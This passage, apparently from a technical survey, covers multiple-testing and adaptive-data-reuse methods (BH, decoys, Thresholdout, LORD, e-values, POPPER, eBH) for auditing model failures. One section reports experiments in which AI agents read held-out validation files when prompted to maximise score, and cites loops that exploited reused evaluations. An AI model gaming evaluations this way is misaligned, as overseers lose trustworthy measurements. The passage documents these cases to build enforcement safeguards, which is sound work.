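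1. On the discovery set, calculate the lift of every property. The sign doesn't matter at this stage, so a property that goes with *fewer* errors can also count.
2. Make decoys. Each decoy is a randomly chosen property with its yes/no labels shuffled among the examples. It applies to as many examples as the original but has no link to the errors.
3. For each possible threshold, count the real properties R and the decoys D with a lift at least that large. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is (L/K) × D / R.
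4. Choose the lowest threshold for which this estimate is at most 0.10, and select every property that reaches it.
5. Measure the selected properties again on the holdout set. JANUS confirms a property if both groups have enough examples, the lift has the same sign as before, and it is at least 10 points.

Step 3 closely resembles BH. The share of decoys that reach the threshold, D/K, replaces the p-value, and multiplying it by L estimates the number of false findings. With ten properties and 200 decoys, JANUS can select six properties only if no more than 12 decoys reach the same threshold.

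### Six confirmed patterns, and two empty reports

The first audit had a known difficulty. Repantis and colleagues gave the model documents with linked tables and asked for a renewal code. In half of the 160 questions, getting from a project to its code took three lookups instead of one. The model answered 102 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties:

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
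|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing extra rows | 70.0% | 31.4% |
| Long chain, confusing extra rows | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Long chain, tables flattened into text | 57.5% | 29.2% |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% |

Repantis and colleagues treat the first five as a single pattern, and the numbers support this. The rates imply that the model failed on 72.5% of the long-chain questions whose tables were not flattened, so flattening went with a lower failure rate among long-chain questions. The combination of long chains and flattened tables still appears as a failure pattern because its comparison group includes all the easy questions with short chains.

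The other two audits used public benchmarks with no known patterns. MuSiQue's questions require combining several facts, and LongBench v2's questions are about long documents. JANUS confirmed none of 7 properties on 150 MuSiQue questions and none of 41 on 115 LongBench questions. SliceLine, a tool that searches for groups with many errors, found a LongBench group with a 93% error rate, but it did not have to pass the same checks.

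Standard tests gave similar results. Repantis and colleagues calculated exact permutation p-values for the same properties and applied several correction rules, followed by the same holdout check. BH at 10% confirmed the same six properties in the first audit, and no rule confirmed anything on the benchmarks. Max-T at 5% confirmed three properties and BH at 5% only two, although max-T limits the stricter error rate. Overlap among the ten properties probably helped max-T. Repantis and colleagues caution that max-T's guarantee is straightforward only when none of the properties has a real effect, and needs further assumptions when some do.

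A separate analysis of LongBench, with a different split, shows why the correction has to include discarded hypotheses. Of 34 properties, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction on the discovery set. Questions with many names had the most striking lift, −36 points, with a p-value of 0.008. BH correction over all 34 properties raised that p-value to 0.28. Correcting over only the 12 largest lifts would have raised it to just under 0.10, and the property would have passed. On the holdout set, its lift was −5 points.

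### More false reports than BH

To see what happens when there is nothing to find, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, with the properties held fixed, and ran both methods on each shuffle. Every finding was then false. These are the shares of runs with at least one finding:

| Audit | BH, discovery | JANUS, discovery | BH, after holdout | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
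| Linked tables | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

The LongBench figure of 23% is so high because there were only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If no decoy reaches a threshold, the estimated false proportion is zero and a single property can pass. If all 141 lifts were independent and equally variable, the largest would belong to a property rather than a decoy 29% of the time, which is not far from 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the share of runs with a false discovery fell to 9.8%.

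Adding one to the decoy count, as in a permutation p-value, would prevent a zero estimate, but JANUS would then need at least 409 decoys before even one of 41 properties could pass. There is little reason to use decoys when each property has a yes/no label, because exact p-values are available and BH gave fewer false reports. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better than BH, and they say it has no guaranteed FDR. The holdout check helped both methods, but it is not a significance test, and BH's guarantee doesn't automatically cover the findings that remain after it.

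### What an empty report means

Repantis and colleagues also measured how often JANUS finds a real pattern. They simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a chosen amount and applied to about half the examples. JANUS confirmed it this often:

| Audit size | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Lift needed for about 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
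| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A lift of 15 points would be a serious weakness in most classifiers, but an audit the size of the LongBench one would miss it 96% of the time. If there were no patterns, the same audit would return an empty report about 92% of the time. An empty report is almost equally likely in both cases, so it provides very little evidence about whether the weakness exists.

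Switching to another correction would not solve this, because the samples are too small. The LongBench discovery set had 55 questions. With a Bonferroni correction at 0.10 for 41 hypotheses, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 325 examples per group to distinguish a 55% error rate from 40% with 80% power, or 650 examples for discovery alone. BH could need fewer, but only if several other properties also had real effects.

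The holdout check needs its own examples. By an approximate formula from Repantis and colleagues, it takes about 280 to give a true lift of 15 points an 80% chance of measuring at least 10. If both steps have 80% power, a pattern with that lift passes the whole audit only 64% of the time. A true lift of exactly 10 points would pass the holdout check only about half the time, even with more examples. A developer who cares about lifts of that size therefore has to set the holdout minimum well below 10 points.

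## When test results shape the next hypothesis

Bonferroni, BH and BY all assume that the developer fixed the list of hypotheses before testing, which isn't true of a loop that revises its hypotheses. Suppose closed umbrellas show no clear lift, and the proposer reads the errors and suggests compact umbrellas instead. With a different sample of photographs, it might have suggested wet umbrellas. Correcting for the two tests in the log is therefore not enough if the second uses the same photographs, because the correction doesn't account for the hypotheses that the loop would have tested if the errors had been different.

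### Three ways to go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, including photographs from a search that moved towards failures.

A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate confirmation set, but reusing that set round after round can also mislead them. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated the problem with 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept those that also correlated with it in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Each check revealed a little about the chance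 patterns in the holdout set, and the classifier combined those patterns. A loop does the same if it proposes "closed umbrellas indoors in dim light" because all three conditions had slightly raised failure rates in the confirmation set.

The third mistake is to keep revising until something passes, which causes trouble even with new data in every round. If a false explanation passes a round with probability 0.1, the probability that at least one passes in ten independent rounds is

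1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Even if the chance of a false positive is only 0.05 per round, the chance of at least one in ten independent rounds is 40%. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, note that standard corrections can account for repeated attempts but not for reuse of the data, because they assume that nobody used the evaluation set to choose the hypotheses.

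### SAIA: revising until an explanation fits

SAIA, the agent that *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduced in October 2025, is a good example of such a loop. It looks for attributes that raise or lower a vision model's score for an object, such as flowers next to a vase. Each round has two stages:

1. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes short programs to investigate the model. It can fetch the real images with the highest scores, generate or edit images, and have another model describe what several images have in common. It lists hypotheses, tests them and settles on one explanation.
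2. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high according to the explanation and ten for images that should score low. All 20 show the object, but only the first ten have the attribute. An image generator produces the pictures and the vision model scores them.

If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops and returns the explanation. Otherwise the agent sees the images and their scores and starts another round. In one case the agent had concluded that a model favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the agent revised its explanation. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no explanation has passed after ten, it returns the one whose predicted scores best match the actual scores. Ten rounds cost about $3.

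The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 types. Each model combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute. A bird detector, for example, might give its full score only to birds on a beach and a reduced score to others. The researchers used each explanation to predict which of 20 generated images would score high, and the number of correct predictions rose steadily over the rounds. SAIA also beat a baseline that ran ten agents without the second stage and kept the best explanation, so revising helped more than trying ten times. When GPT-4 compared explanations with the planted truth, it chose SAIA's over those of three baselines 59% to 62% of the time for strong dependencies (50% would be a tie).

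Ten other models had two planted attributes each. SAIA found both in 80% of the models that responded only when both were present, but in only 20% of those that responded to either one, probably because it stopped after finding one. It also did worse on unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it proposes.

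SAIA then examined two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by a classroom background and scientists by a traditional laboratory. It also reported that crosswalks raise YOLOv8's score for pedestrians, and that cyclists score higher when seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle. The YOLOv8 hypotheses would be useful for a driving system, but they concern scores, and a lower score becomes an error only if it changes the model's output.

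### What fresh images protect against

SAIA tests each explanation on newly generated images instead of the ones that suggested it, which avoids the first two mistakes. It doesn't protect against repeated attempts, and its threshold has no known false-positive rate. All 130 test models had a planted dependency, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often SAIA would report a dependency in a model without one.

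Returning the best of ten failed explanations is riskier still. Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and none of the ten explanations is related to them. The gap in mean score between two groups of ten images then has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the largest of ten such gaps will average about 10 points in the predicted direction.

Fresh images from the same generator also share its quirks, such as drawing crosswalks only in bright daylight.

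To deal with the repeated attempts, the developer can treat the loop's answer as a proposal and test it once on a fresh sample of images. The number of earlier rounds then doesn't matter, because none of them affected the new images.

### The cost of new data

For labelled photographs, this remedy means splitting the data into an exploration set and a confirmation set before the loop starts. With half the data in each, the smallest lift the final test can reliably detect is about 1.4 times as large as with all the data. The confirmation set can be used only once in this design, so testing a revised hypothesis requires new photographs.

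The alternative is to use fresh data in every round and divide the error rate among the rounds. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach to decide which changes an AI agent may make to itself. The approach is valid if the developer freezes each candidate before collecting its sample. With ten rounds and an overall error limit of 5%, each test has a threshold of 0.005. To tell a 20% failure rate from 10% with 80% power, each round needs about 333 examples per group, or 3,330 per group for all ten. A single test at the end needs 196 per group. Testing every round this way is therefore worthwhile only if the developer needs a reliable answer before the loop continues.

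### Telling the proposer only "pass" or "fail"

A loop can test several hypotheses on one confirmation set, with a simple correction for their number, if the proposer learns only whether each one passed and the loop stops at the first pass. Until then, the proposer has received nothing but fails. Its second proposal is whatever it would write after one fail, its third whatever it would write after two, and so on. The confirmation set therefore doesn't affect the content of the proposals, which amount to a list fixed in advance. Testing each of ten hypotheses at the 0.005 significance level on the same photographs keeps the probability of a false finding below 5%.

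If the loop continues after a pass, the proposer can receive many sequences of answers. Two passes in nine rounds can occur in 36 orders, and each order may lead to a different tenth hypothesis. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, divides the allowed error rate among all possible sequences. With one candidate per round and an overall limit of 0.05, the first test gets an error rate of 0.0125. If two of the first nine tests passed, the tenth gets about 0.000001.

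Sun and colleagues tried REUSE with a language model that proposed changes to a classification program over 200 rounds, testing every change on the same examples. With the other methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Every change accepted with REUSE was a real improvement, and the final program scored within 0.04 percentage points of the best program produced by the other methods. REUSE tests for improvements instead of failures, but the same counting argument works for any pass/fail test.

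Withholding the scores may not hurt the search much. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based research agents either each new model's full validation score or a single bit indicating whether it beat the best so far. The agents did at least as well with the single bit. They also found little overfitting in ordinary use, even with full scores. But when they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Most of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Chance affects the score much more on a slice of 200 photographs, so the finding of little overfitting may not carry over to failure hypotheses.

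### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that gives numerical answers from a holdout set many times over. The developer can explore the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the program:

1. The developer calculates an average on the training set, for example the share of photographs that show a closed umbrella and get the wrong label.
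2. The program calculates the same average on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, with a little random noise added, it returns the training value. The developer learns only that the value held up.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

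The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It ensures that replacing any one example would barely change the probability of any answer. The answers reveal very little about particular examples, so later hypotheses can't fit those examples' quirks. In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set.

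According to *The Generic Holdout*, a dataset of *n* examples can answer exponentially many questions if earlier answers don't influence later ones. Careless reuse reduces that number to one proportional to *n*, and the reusable holdout raises it to one proportional to *n*².

These growth rates leave out large constants. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact sample size. For 60 questions, a budget of ten and 95% confidence that every answer is within 5 percentage points, its formula requires about 52 million examples. If the 60 questions are fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,600 for the same accuracy and confidence. The program worked in the simulation with only 10,000 holdout examples, far fewer than its guarantee requires, but a developer who uses so few has no proven error rate.

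Small slices cause another problem. If closed umbrellas make up 2% of all photographs, misclassified closed umbrellas can't exceed 2% of either set. The two values will almost never differ by 4 points, so the program will nearly always return the training value, however badly it overstates the failure rate. For most failure hypotheses, a final confirmation set or pass/fail answers are more practical.

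### Why a selected lift shrinks

The luck that helps a hypothesis stand out doesn't carry over to new data. Suppose 60 slices all have a failure rate of 15% and their comparison groups have a rate of 10%, so the true lift is always 5 points. The developer measures each lift with 200 photographs per group, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points. If the measurements are independent, the largest measured lift will average about 12.6 points. On new photographs, the lift for that same slice will average 5 points.

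Selecting hypotheses by a significance test also inflates their measured lift, even when there is only one hypothesis. A slice with a true lift of 5 points passes a two-sided test at 0.05 in about a third of such experiments, and the measured lift averages 8.6 points when it passes. A report that gives confirmation-set lifts only for the hypotheses that passed will therefore still exaggerate them somewhat, which is a good reason to publish the lifts of all the hypotheses that reached the confirmation set.

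A developer without new data can make a rough correction:

expected true lift = μ + (measured lift − μ) × v / (v + s²).

Here μ is the average true lift across the hypotheses, v is the variance of the true lifts, and s is the standard error of one measurement. The formula assumes that the true lifts and the measurement errors are both normally distributed. If the true lifts average 2 points with a standard deviation of 3, a measured lift of 12 points shrinks to about 6.5. The developer can estimate v by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured lifts, which is roughly v + s². Shrinkage can be much larger in small samples. In the analysis by Repantis and colleagues, a lift of −36 points shrank to −5 on the holdout set.

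### Alpha-investing in Slice Finder

Even if every hypothesis gets a valid test, BH doesn't work for a list that is still growing. Online methods decide on each hypothesis as it arrives and never revise the decision.

Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues' tool for tabular data, uses alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error rate as money in an account. The account starts with, say, 0.05. Before each test, the developer chooses a threshold *a*. A finding adds 0.05 to the balance, and a test without a finding subtracts *a*/(1 − *a*). The balance must never fall below zero.

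Slice Finder stakes the whole balance on every test. It tests large slices with large effects first, on the assumption that most real weaknesses are among them. The table compares this with a cautious policy that risks a quarter of the balance each time:

| Test | p-value | Threshold, all staked | Balance after | Threshold, quarter staked | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
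| 2 | 0.012 | 0.091 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.1625 |

Staking all the alpha-wealth on each test allows generous thresholds as long as every test yields a discovery, but the first one that doesn't ends the search. The cautious policy still has enough alpha-wealth to test the fourth hypothesis. On the census data, Chung and colleagues found that alpha-investing identified weak slices slightly more accurately than BH or Bonferroni.

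However, Slice Finder breaks one of the method's conditions. Before testing, it discards every slice whose effect size φ is below a minimum, and it measures φ on the same data it uses for the test. If the comparison group is large and the losses vary equally in both groups, the test statistic for a slice of *n* examples is about φ√*n*. Several of the experiments used a minimum φ of 0.4. A slice of 30 examples that just reaches this minimum has a p-value of about 0.02, so it passes the first threshold of 0.048. Out of 1,000 such slices with no real effect, nearly 20 would survive the filter by chance, and all of them would then pass the test and add to the balance. The other 980 or so would never be tested, so they would not reduce the balance. Filtering on exploration data and testing on a separate set would solve this.

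Alpha-investing also controls a slightly different error rate, the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), which is the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings. The FDR is the share of a run's findings that are false, averaged over runs. Suppose half of all runs report one false finding and nothing else, and the other half report 99 true ones. The mFDR is 1%, but the FDR is 50%. Javanmard and Montanari (2015) point out in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for the FDR.

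### LOND and LORD

Javanmard and Montanari proposed two methods that do control the FDR. Both start with a sequence of positive numbers β₁, β₂, β₃, ... that add up to the chosen limit. LOND (levels based on number of discoveries) sets the threshold for hypothesis *i* to

αᵢ = βᵢ × (findings so far + 1).

LORD (levels based on recent discovery) tests the first hypothesis at level β₁, the second at β₂ and so on, but returns to β₁ after each discovery.

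The order of the hypotheses matters a great deal. Take the ten p-values from the comparison of BH and Bonferroni, a limit of 0.10, and numbers that fall in proportion to 1/*i*², which makes β₁ about 0.061 and β₁₀ about 0.0006. The methods then report this many findings:

| Method | Smallest p-value first | Largest p-value first |
|---|---|---|
| BH | 6 | 6 |
| LORD | 6 | 0 |
| LOND | 3 | 0 |
| LOND, any dependence | 2 | 0 |

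A developer can rank the hypotheses by their results on the exploration set and test the most promising first, but can't sort them by the p-values themselves.

Both methods are valid if the p-values are independent. More precisely, LOND requires that a hypothesis with no lift passes no more often than its threshold allows, given the number of earlier findings. LORD has the same requirement, but given the time of the latest finding. Its FDR guarantee applies at the moment of each finding. The last row of the table uses a version of LOND that allows any dependence between tests by dividing βᵢ by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*i*, as BY does for a fixed list. On data about 12,600 genes and prostate cancer, this version found 203 genes at a limit of 0.05. BY, which had all the p-values at once, found those 203 genes and 256 others.

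The version that allows any dependence between p-values suits overlapping slices, but it still assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. That isn't true if results on the confirmation set have shaped the hypotheses, for example because the proposer has read the errors in that set. Dwork and colleagues make the same criticism of online methods in general. In a loop, LOND and LORD therefore need fresh data for each hypothesis or strict limits on what the proposer learns. They also assume a fixed sample for each test, whereas e-values allow a developer to look at the results as they come in.

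### Keeping the test data out of the agent's reach

An agent that writes and runs its own code can break any of these procedures by accident. It might load every file in a folder, including the confirmation set, or repeat a failed test without recording the first attempt. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that prevents such mistakes instead of relying on instructions in a prompt. The agent can't run a test without updating the LORD account. A program that the agent can't change loads the test data and calculates the p-value. Each hypothesis gets its own part of the data, chosen in advance.

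In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them real, testing each one at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the real effects. A version of LORD reduced the FDR to 1.1%, far below the 5% limit, but found only 29% of the real effects.

A correct account of the tests doesn't help if the p-values are wrong. In one case study, an agent tried five ways to improve a wine classifier. The original software compared models with a t-test that mistakenly treated 30 overlapping splits of the data as independent. Three of the five had p-values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's strict thresholds. With a permutation test on separate examples, their p-values were between 0.125 and 1, and none passed. In a check on models with no real difference, the t-test had a false-positive rate of 37% instead of 5%.

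Sargsyan also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write code that reads the validation file after being told where it was. With ordinary instructions, none of the 50 programs per dataset tried to read it. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and encouraged the model to load any data it could find, every working program read the file. Running the same programs in an environment without the file prevented all of them from reading it. The experiment shows that removing the file prevents this kind of leak even when the prompt encourages it, but gives no evidence that such leaks are common by accident. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), however, reports that language-model search loops exploited a reused evaluation even though nothing in the task encouraged them to.

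For a failure-testing loop, the equivalent is a tool that accepts a hypothesis and returns only "pass" or "fail". The tool fixes the hypothesis's wording, selects the photographs, runs the membership judge and the classifier, and records every attempt, including the failed ones. Hiding the files from the language model works only for private data, because the model may have been trained on a public benchmark or may be able to download it.

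## Sequential testing with e-values

LOND and LORD need a fixed sample for each test, so the developer has to commit to 200 photographs even if the first 50 would be enough to decide, and can't add another 100 when the result is borderline. Ordinary p-values require this rule because a developer who calculates one after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, has a false-alarm rate of about 19%. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science to this kind of peeking. E-values measure evidence in a way that lets the developer check the result after every batch and stop at any time.

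### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the classifier misses at most 8% of closed umbrellas. A developer who doubts this starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes all of it on each new photograph. An error multiplies the money by 2.5, and a correct label multiplies it by 0.87. If the true failure rate is exactly 8%, the average multiplier is

0.08 × 2.5 + 0.92 × 0.87 ≈ 1,

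so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the developer loses money on average. Someone who turns one dollar into 50 has either been very lucky or bet against a false hypothesis.

The money is an e-value, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, trace the appeal of e-values to this betting interpretation. An e-value also has a simple threshold. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, because otherwise the average would be above 1. In general,

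P(e ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

The multipliers 0.20/0.08 and 0.80/0.92 suit a developer who expects a 20% failure rate. If that guess is right, the money grows by about 7% per photograph and typically reaches $20 after 40 to 50 photographs. If the true rate is 12%, the money tends to shrink even though the null hypothesis is false. A bad guess about the effect size reduces the test's power but doesn't create false findings.

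This game requires a known baseline, here 8%. When the baseline is estimated from a comparison group, it is usually easier to run an ordinary test on each batch and convert the p-value to an e-value.

### Converting a p-value

Vovk and Wang describe a simple conversion,

e = k × p^(k − 1),

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 or lean towards the high end. The average of k × p^(k − 1) over an even spread is exactly 1, so the result is an e-value. With k = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5/√p.

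| p-value | e-value, k = 0.5 | e-value, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.0003 | 29 | 132 |

A smaller k gives a larger e-value when the p-value is very small and a smaller e-value when the p-value is large. Picking the best k after seeing the p-value is invalid, because the result would no longer average at most 1.

Converting a p-value to an e-value loses evidence. No choice of k turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value above 2.5, and with k = 0.5 the e-value reaches 20 only if the p-value is about 0.0006 or less. A developer should therefore use the p-value for a single test with a fixed sample. E-values become useful when the evidence arrives in stages.

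### Multiplying the evidence and stopping early

After each batch, the developer calculates a p-value from that batch alone, converts it, and multiplies it into a running product:

E = e₁ × e₂ × ... × eₜ.

The developer rejects the null hypothesis when E, the product of the batches' e-values, reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. For example, if three batches each have a p-value of 0.02, each gives an e-value of 3.5, and the product first passes 20 at the third batch, when it reaches 44.

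Multiplying the e-values is valid if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 *given everything that happened before it*. On average, the next bet then doesn't increase the developer's money. No rule for when to quit can turn a series of such bets into an expected profit, so the product is an e-value whenever the developer stops. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the testing continues. The developer can use earlier results to choose the size of the next batch, or whether to collect one, but must decide before seeing it. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) notes that p-values that are valid given the past can be converted into e-values that are too.

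Reusing photographs breaks the condition. An agent might analyse the same photographs in ten slightly different ways and get nearly the same p-value each time. With k = 0.5, the product of the ten e-values reaches 20 whenever that p-value is below about 0.14, so the false-positive rate is 14% instead of 5%. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on one another. Averaging the ten e-values is therefore safe, but it yields no more evidence than one of the analyses.

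### POPPER: one hypothesis, several experiments

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use the running product to test a single broad claim through several different experiments. Their system, POPPER, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. Most of its test cases are claims from biology and the social sciences. It works as follows:

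1. A language-model agent designs an experiment that could count against the main null hypothesis, for example that a gene has nothing to do with a certain immune response. It knows which data tables exist and what their columns are called, but can't see the data. It does see the p-values of earlier experiments.
2. A second model rates how relevant the experiment is to the main hypothesis. Experiments with low ratings go back for a new proposal.
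3. Another agent writes and runs code for the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value and multiplies it into the product. It accepts the claim if the product reaches 1/α, and gives up after three or five experiments, depending on the benchmark.

One of the claims was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. Huang and colleagues print the p-values and the running product, and k = 0.5 reproduces them:

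| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that change the gene's activity | none, the test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The printed final value of 30.78 matches, apart from rounding, only if the failed third experiment counts as a p-value of 1. The published algorithm skips failed experiments, which would give about 61.5. Both values are above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1, so the verdict is the same.

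The rule for failed experiments can matter in other cases. With k = 0.5, an experiment lowers the product whenever its p-value is above 0.25. If an agent tends to give up, or its code tends to crash, when the result looks disappointing, skipping failures leaves out many of the experiments that would have lowered the product. Counting each failure as p = 1 avoids this.

### Error control and power

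Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship, and running POPPER on the shuffled data at α = 0.1. They measured power on claims that earlier research supports. DiscoveryBench contains 86 such claims from six fields, and two other benchmarks cover genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench, interleukin-2, interferon-gamma | Power, same order |
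|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| One coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |

POPPER kept its false positive rate at or near the intended 10% and found far more real effects than the coding agent. Fisher's method assumes that the p-values it combines are independent and that nobody used them to decide when to stop, which is not true here. The estimates for POPPER are rough, varying by two to five percentage points between runs. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who tested some of the interleukin-2 claims by hand had error rates and power similar to POPPER's and took nearly ten times as long, but that comparison covered only 18 tasks.

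These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same statistical procedure, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 benchmark was 78%. The guarantee assumes valid p-values, and an agent that analyses data badly doesn't produce them. Current models are much better at this kind of work, but the guarantee still depends on the agent's competence.

### When an experiment doesn't follow from the hypothesis

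POPPER's guarantee also requires that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment is true as well. Otherwise, an experiment can find a real effect unrelated to the claim, and the product of e-values will grow although the claim is false. The jump in false positives without the relevance check shows how often this would happen.

In one false positive, the agent planned to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. It instead tested whether such variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell, so the tiny p-value was irrelevant to the hypothesis. Of 128 runs that ended in a wrong conclusion, 17% involved an experiment that didn't follow from the hypothesis and 36% involved a misread p-value. The relevance check can't catch every such case, because it is prompted to rate how relevant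 an experiment is, and a highly relevant experiment can still come out positive when the claim is false. The check was also somewhat lenient, rating about 85% of a sample of experiments as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

Failure hypotheses have the same problem. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that closed umbrellas have no lift overall, and an agent proposes to test closed umbrellas indoors. If the classifier misses closed umbrellas more often indoors and less often outdoors, the overall lift can be zero while the indoor lift is positive. The indoor test would be valid for a stronger null hypothesis, that being closed makes no difference in any setting, but rejecting that hypothesis shows only that being closed matters in some setting. For most failure hypotheses, the safest approach is to repeat the same test on new batches of photographs from the same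 source.

### eBH: many hypotheses under any dependence

POPPER limits the false-positive rate for one claim at a time, so a developer who runs it on many hypotheses still has to correct for multiple testing. Huang and colleagues suggest passing the final e-values to the eBH procedure, but leave testing this to future work.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, designed eBH as the counterpart of BH. The developer sorts the e-values of all K hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank i for which

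e(i) ≥ K / (i × q),

where q is the limit on the FDR. The developer keeps the hypotheses ranked 1 to i. According to *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022), this is the same as applying BH to the values 1/e.

To prove that eBH limits the expected false share of its list to q, suppose it keeps R hypotheses. Each has an e-value e of at least K/(R × q), so 1/R is at most q × e/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share, so the false share is at most q/K times the sum of the e-values of all hypotheses with no effect. Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most q. This holds however the e-values are related, so overlapping slices need no extra correction. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the individual e-values needn't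 be valid, as long as those of the hypotheses with no effect have an expected sum of at most K.

e-BH has less power than BH. A single finding among 20 hypotheses at q = 0.1 needs an e-value of 200. With k = 0.5 and one batch, that requires a p-value of about 0.000006, whereas BH would accept 0.005. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the limit, so it rejects too few hypotheses. BH is normally the better choice for a developer with a fixed list of hypotheses and fixed samples.

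A loop has the further difficulty that K must be known, and the developer doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses the loop will test. The simplest solution is to reserve room for a maximum number and treat hypotheses that the loop never tests as having an e-value of zero. Suppose a loop tests 20 hypotheses. The four largest e-values are 250, 120, 70 and 40, the rest are close to 1, and q is 0.1:

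| Rank | e-value | Cut-off with room for 20 | Cut-off with room for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 250 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 166.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 125 |

eBH keeps three hypotheses if we reserve room for exactly 20, but none if we reserve room for 50, even though the evidence is the same and the loop never ran the other 30 tests. Reserving room for just 26 would be enough to lose all three.

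### How many findings of an uncorrected search are false

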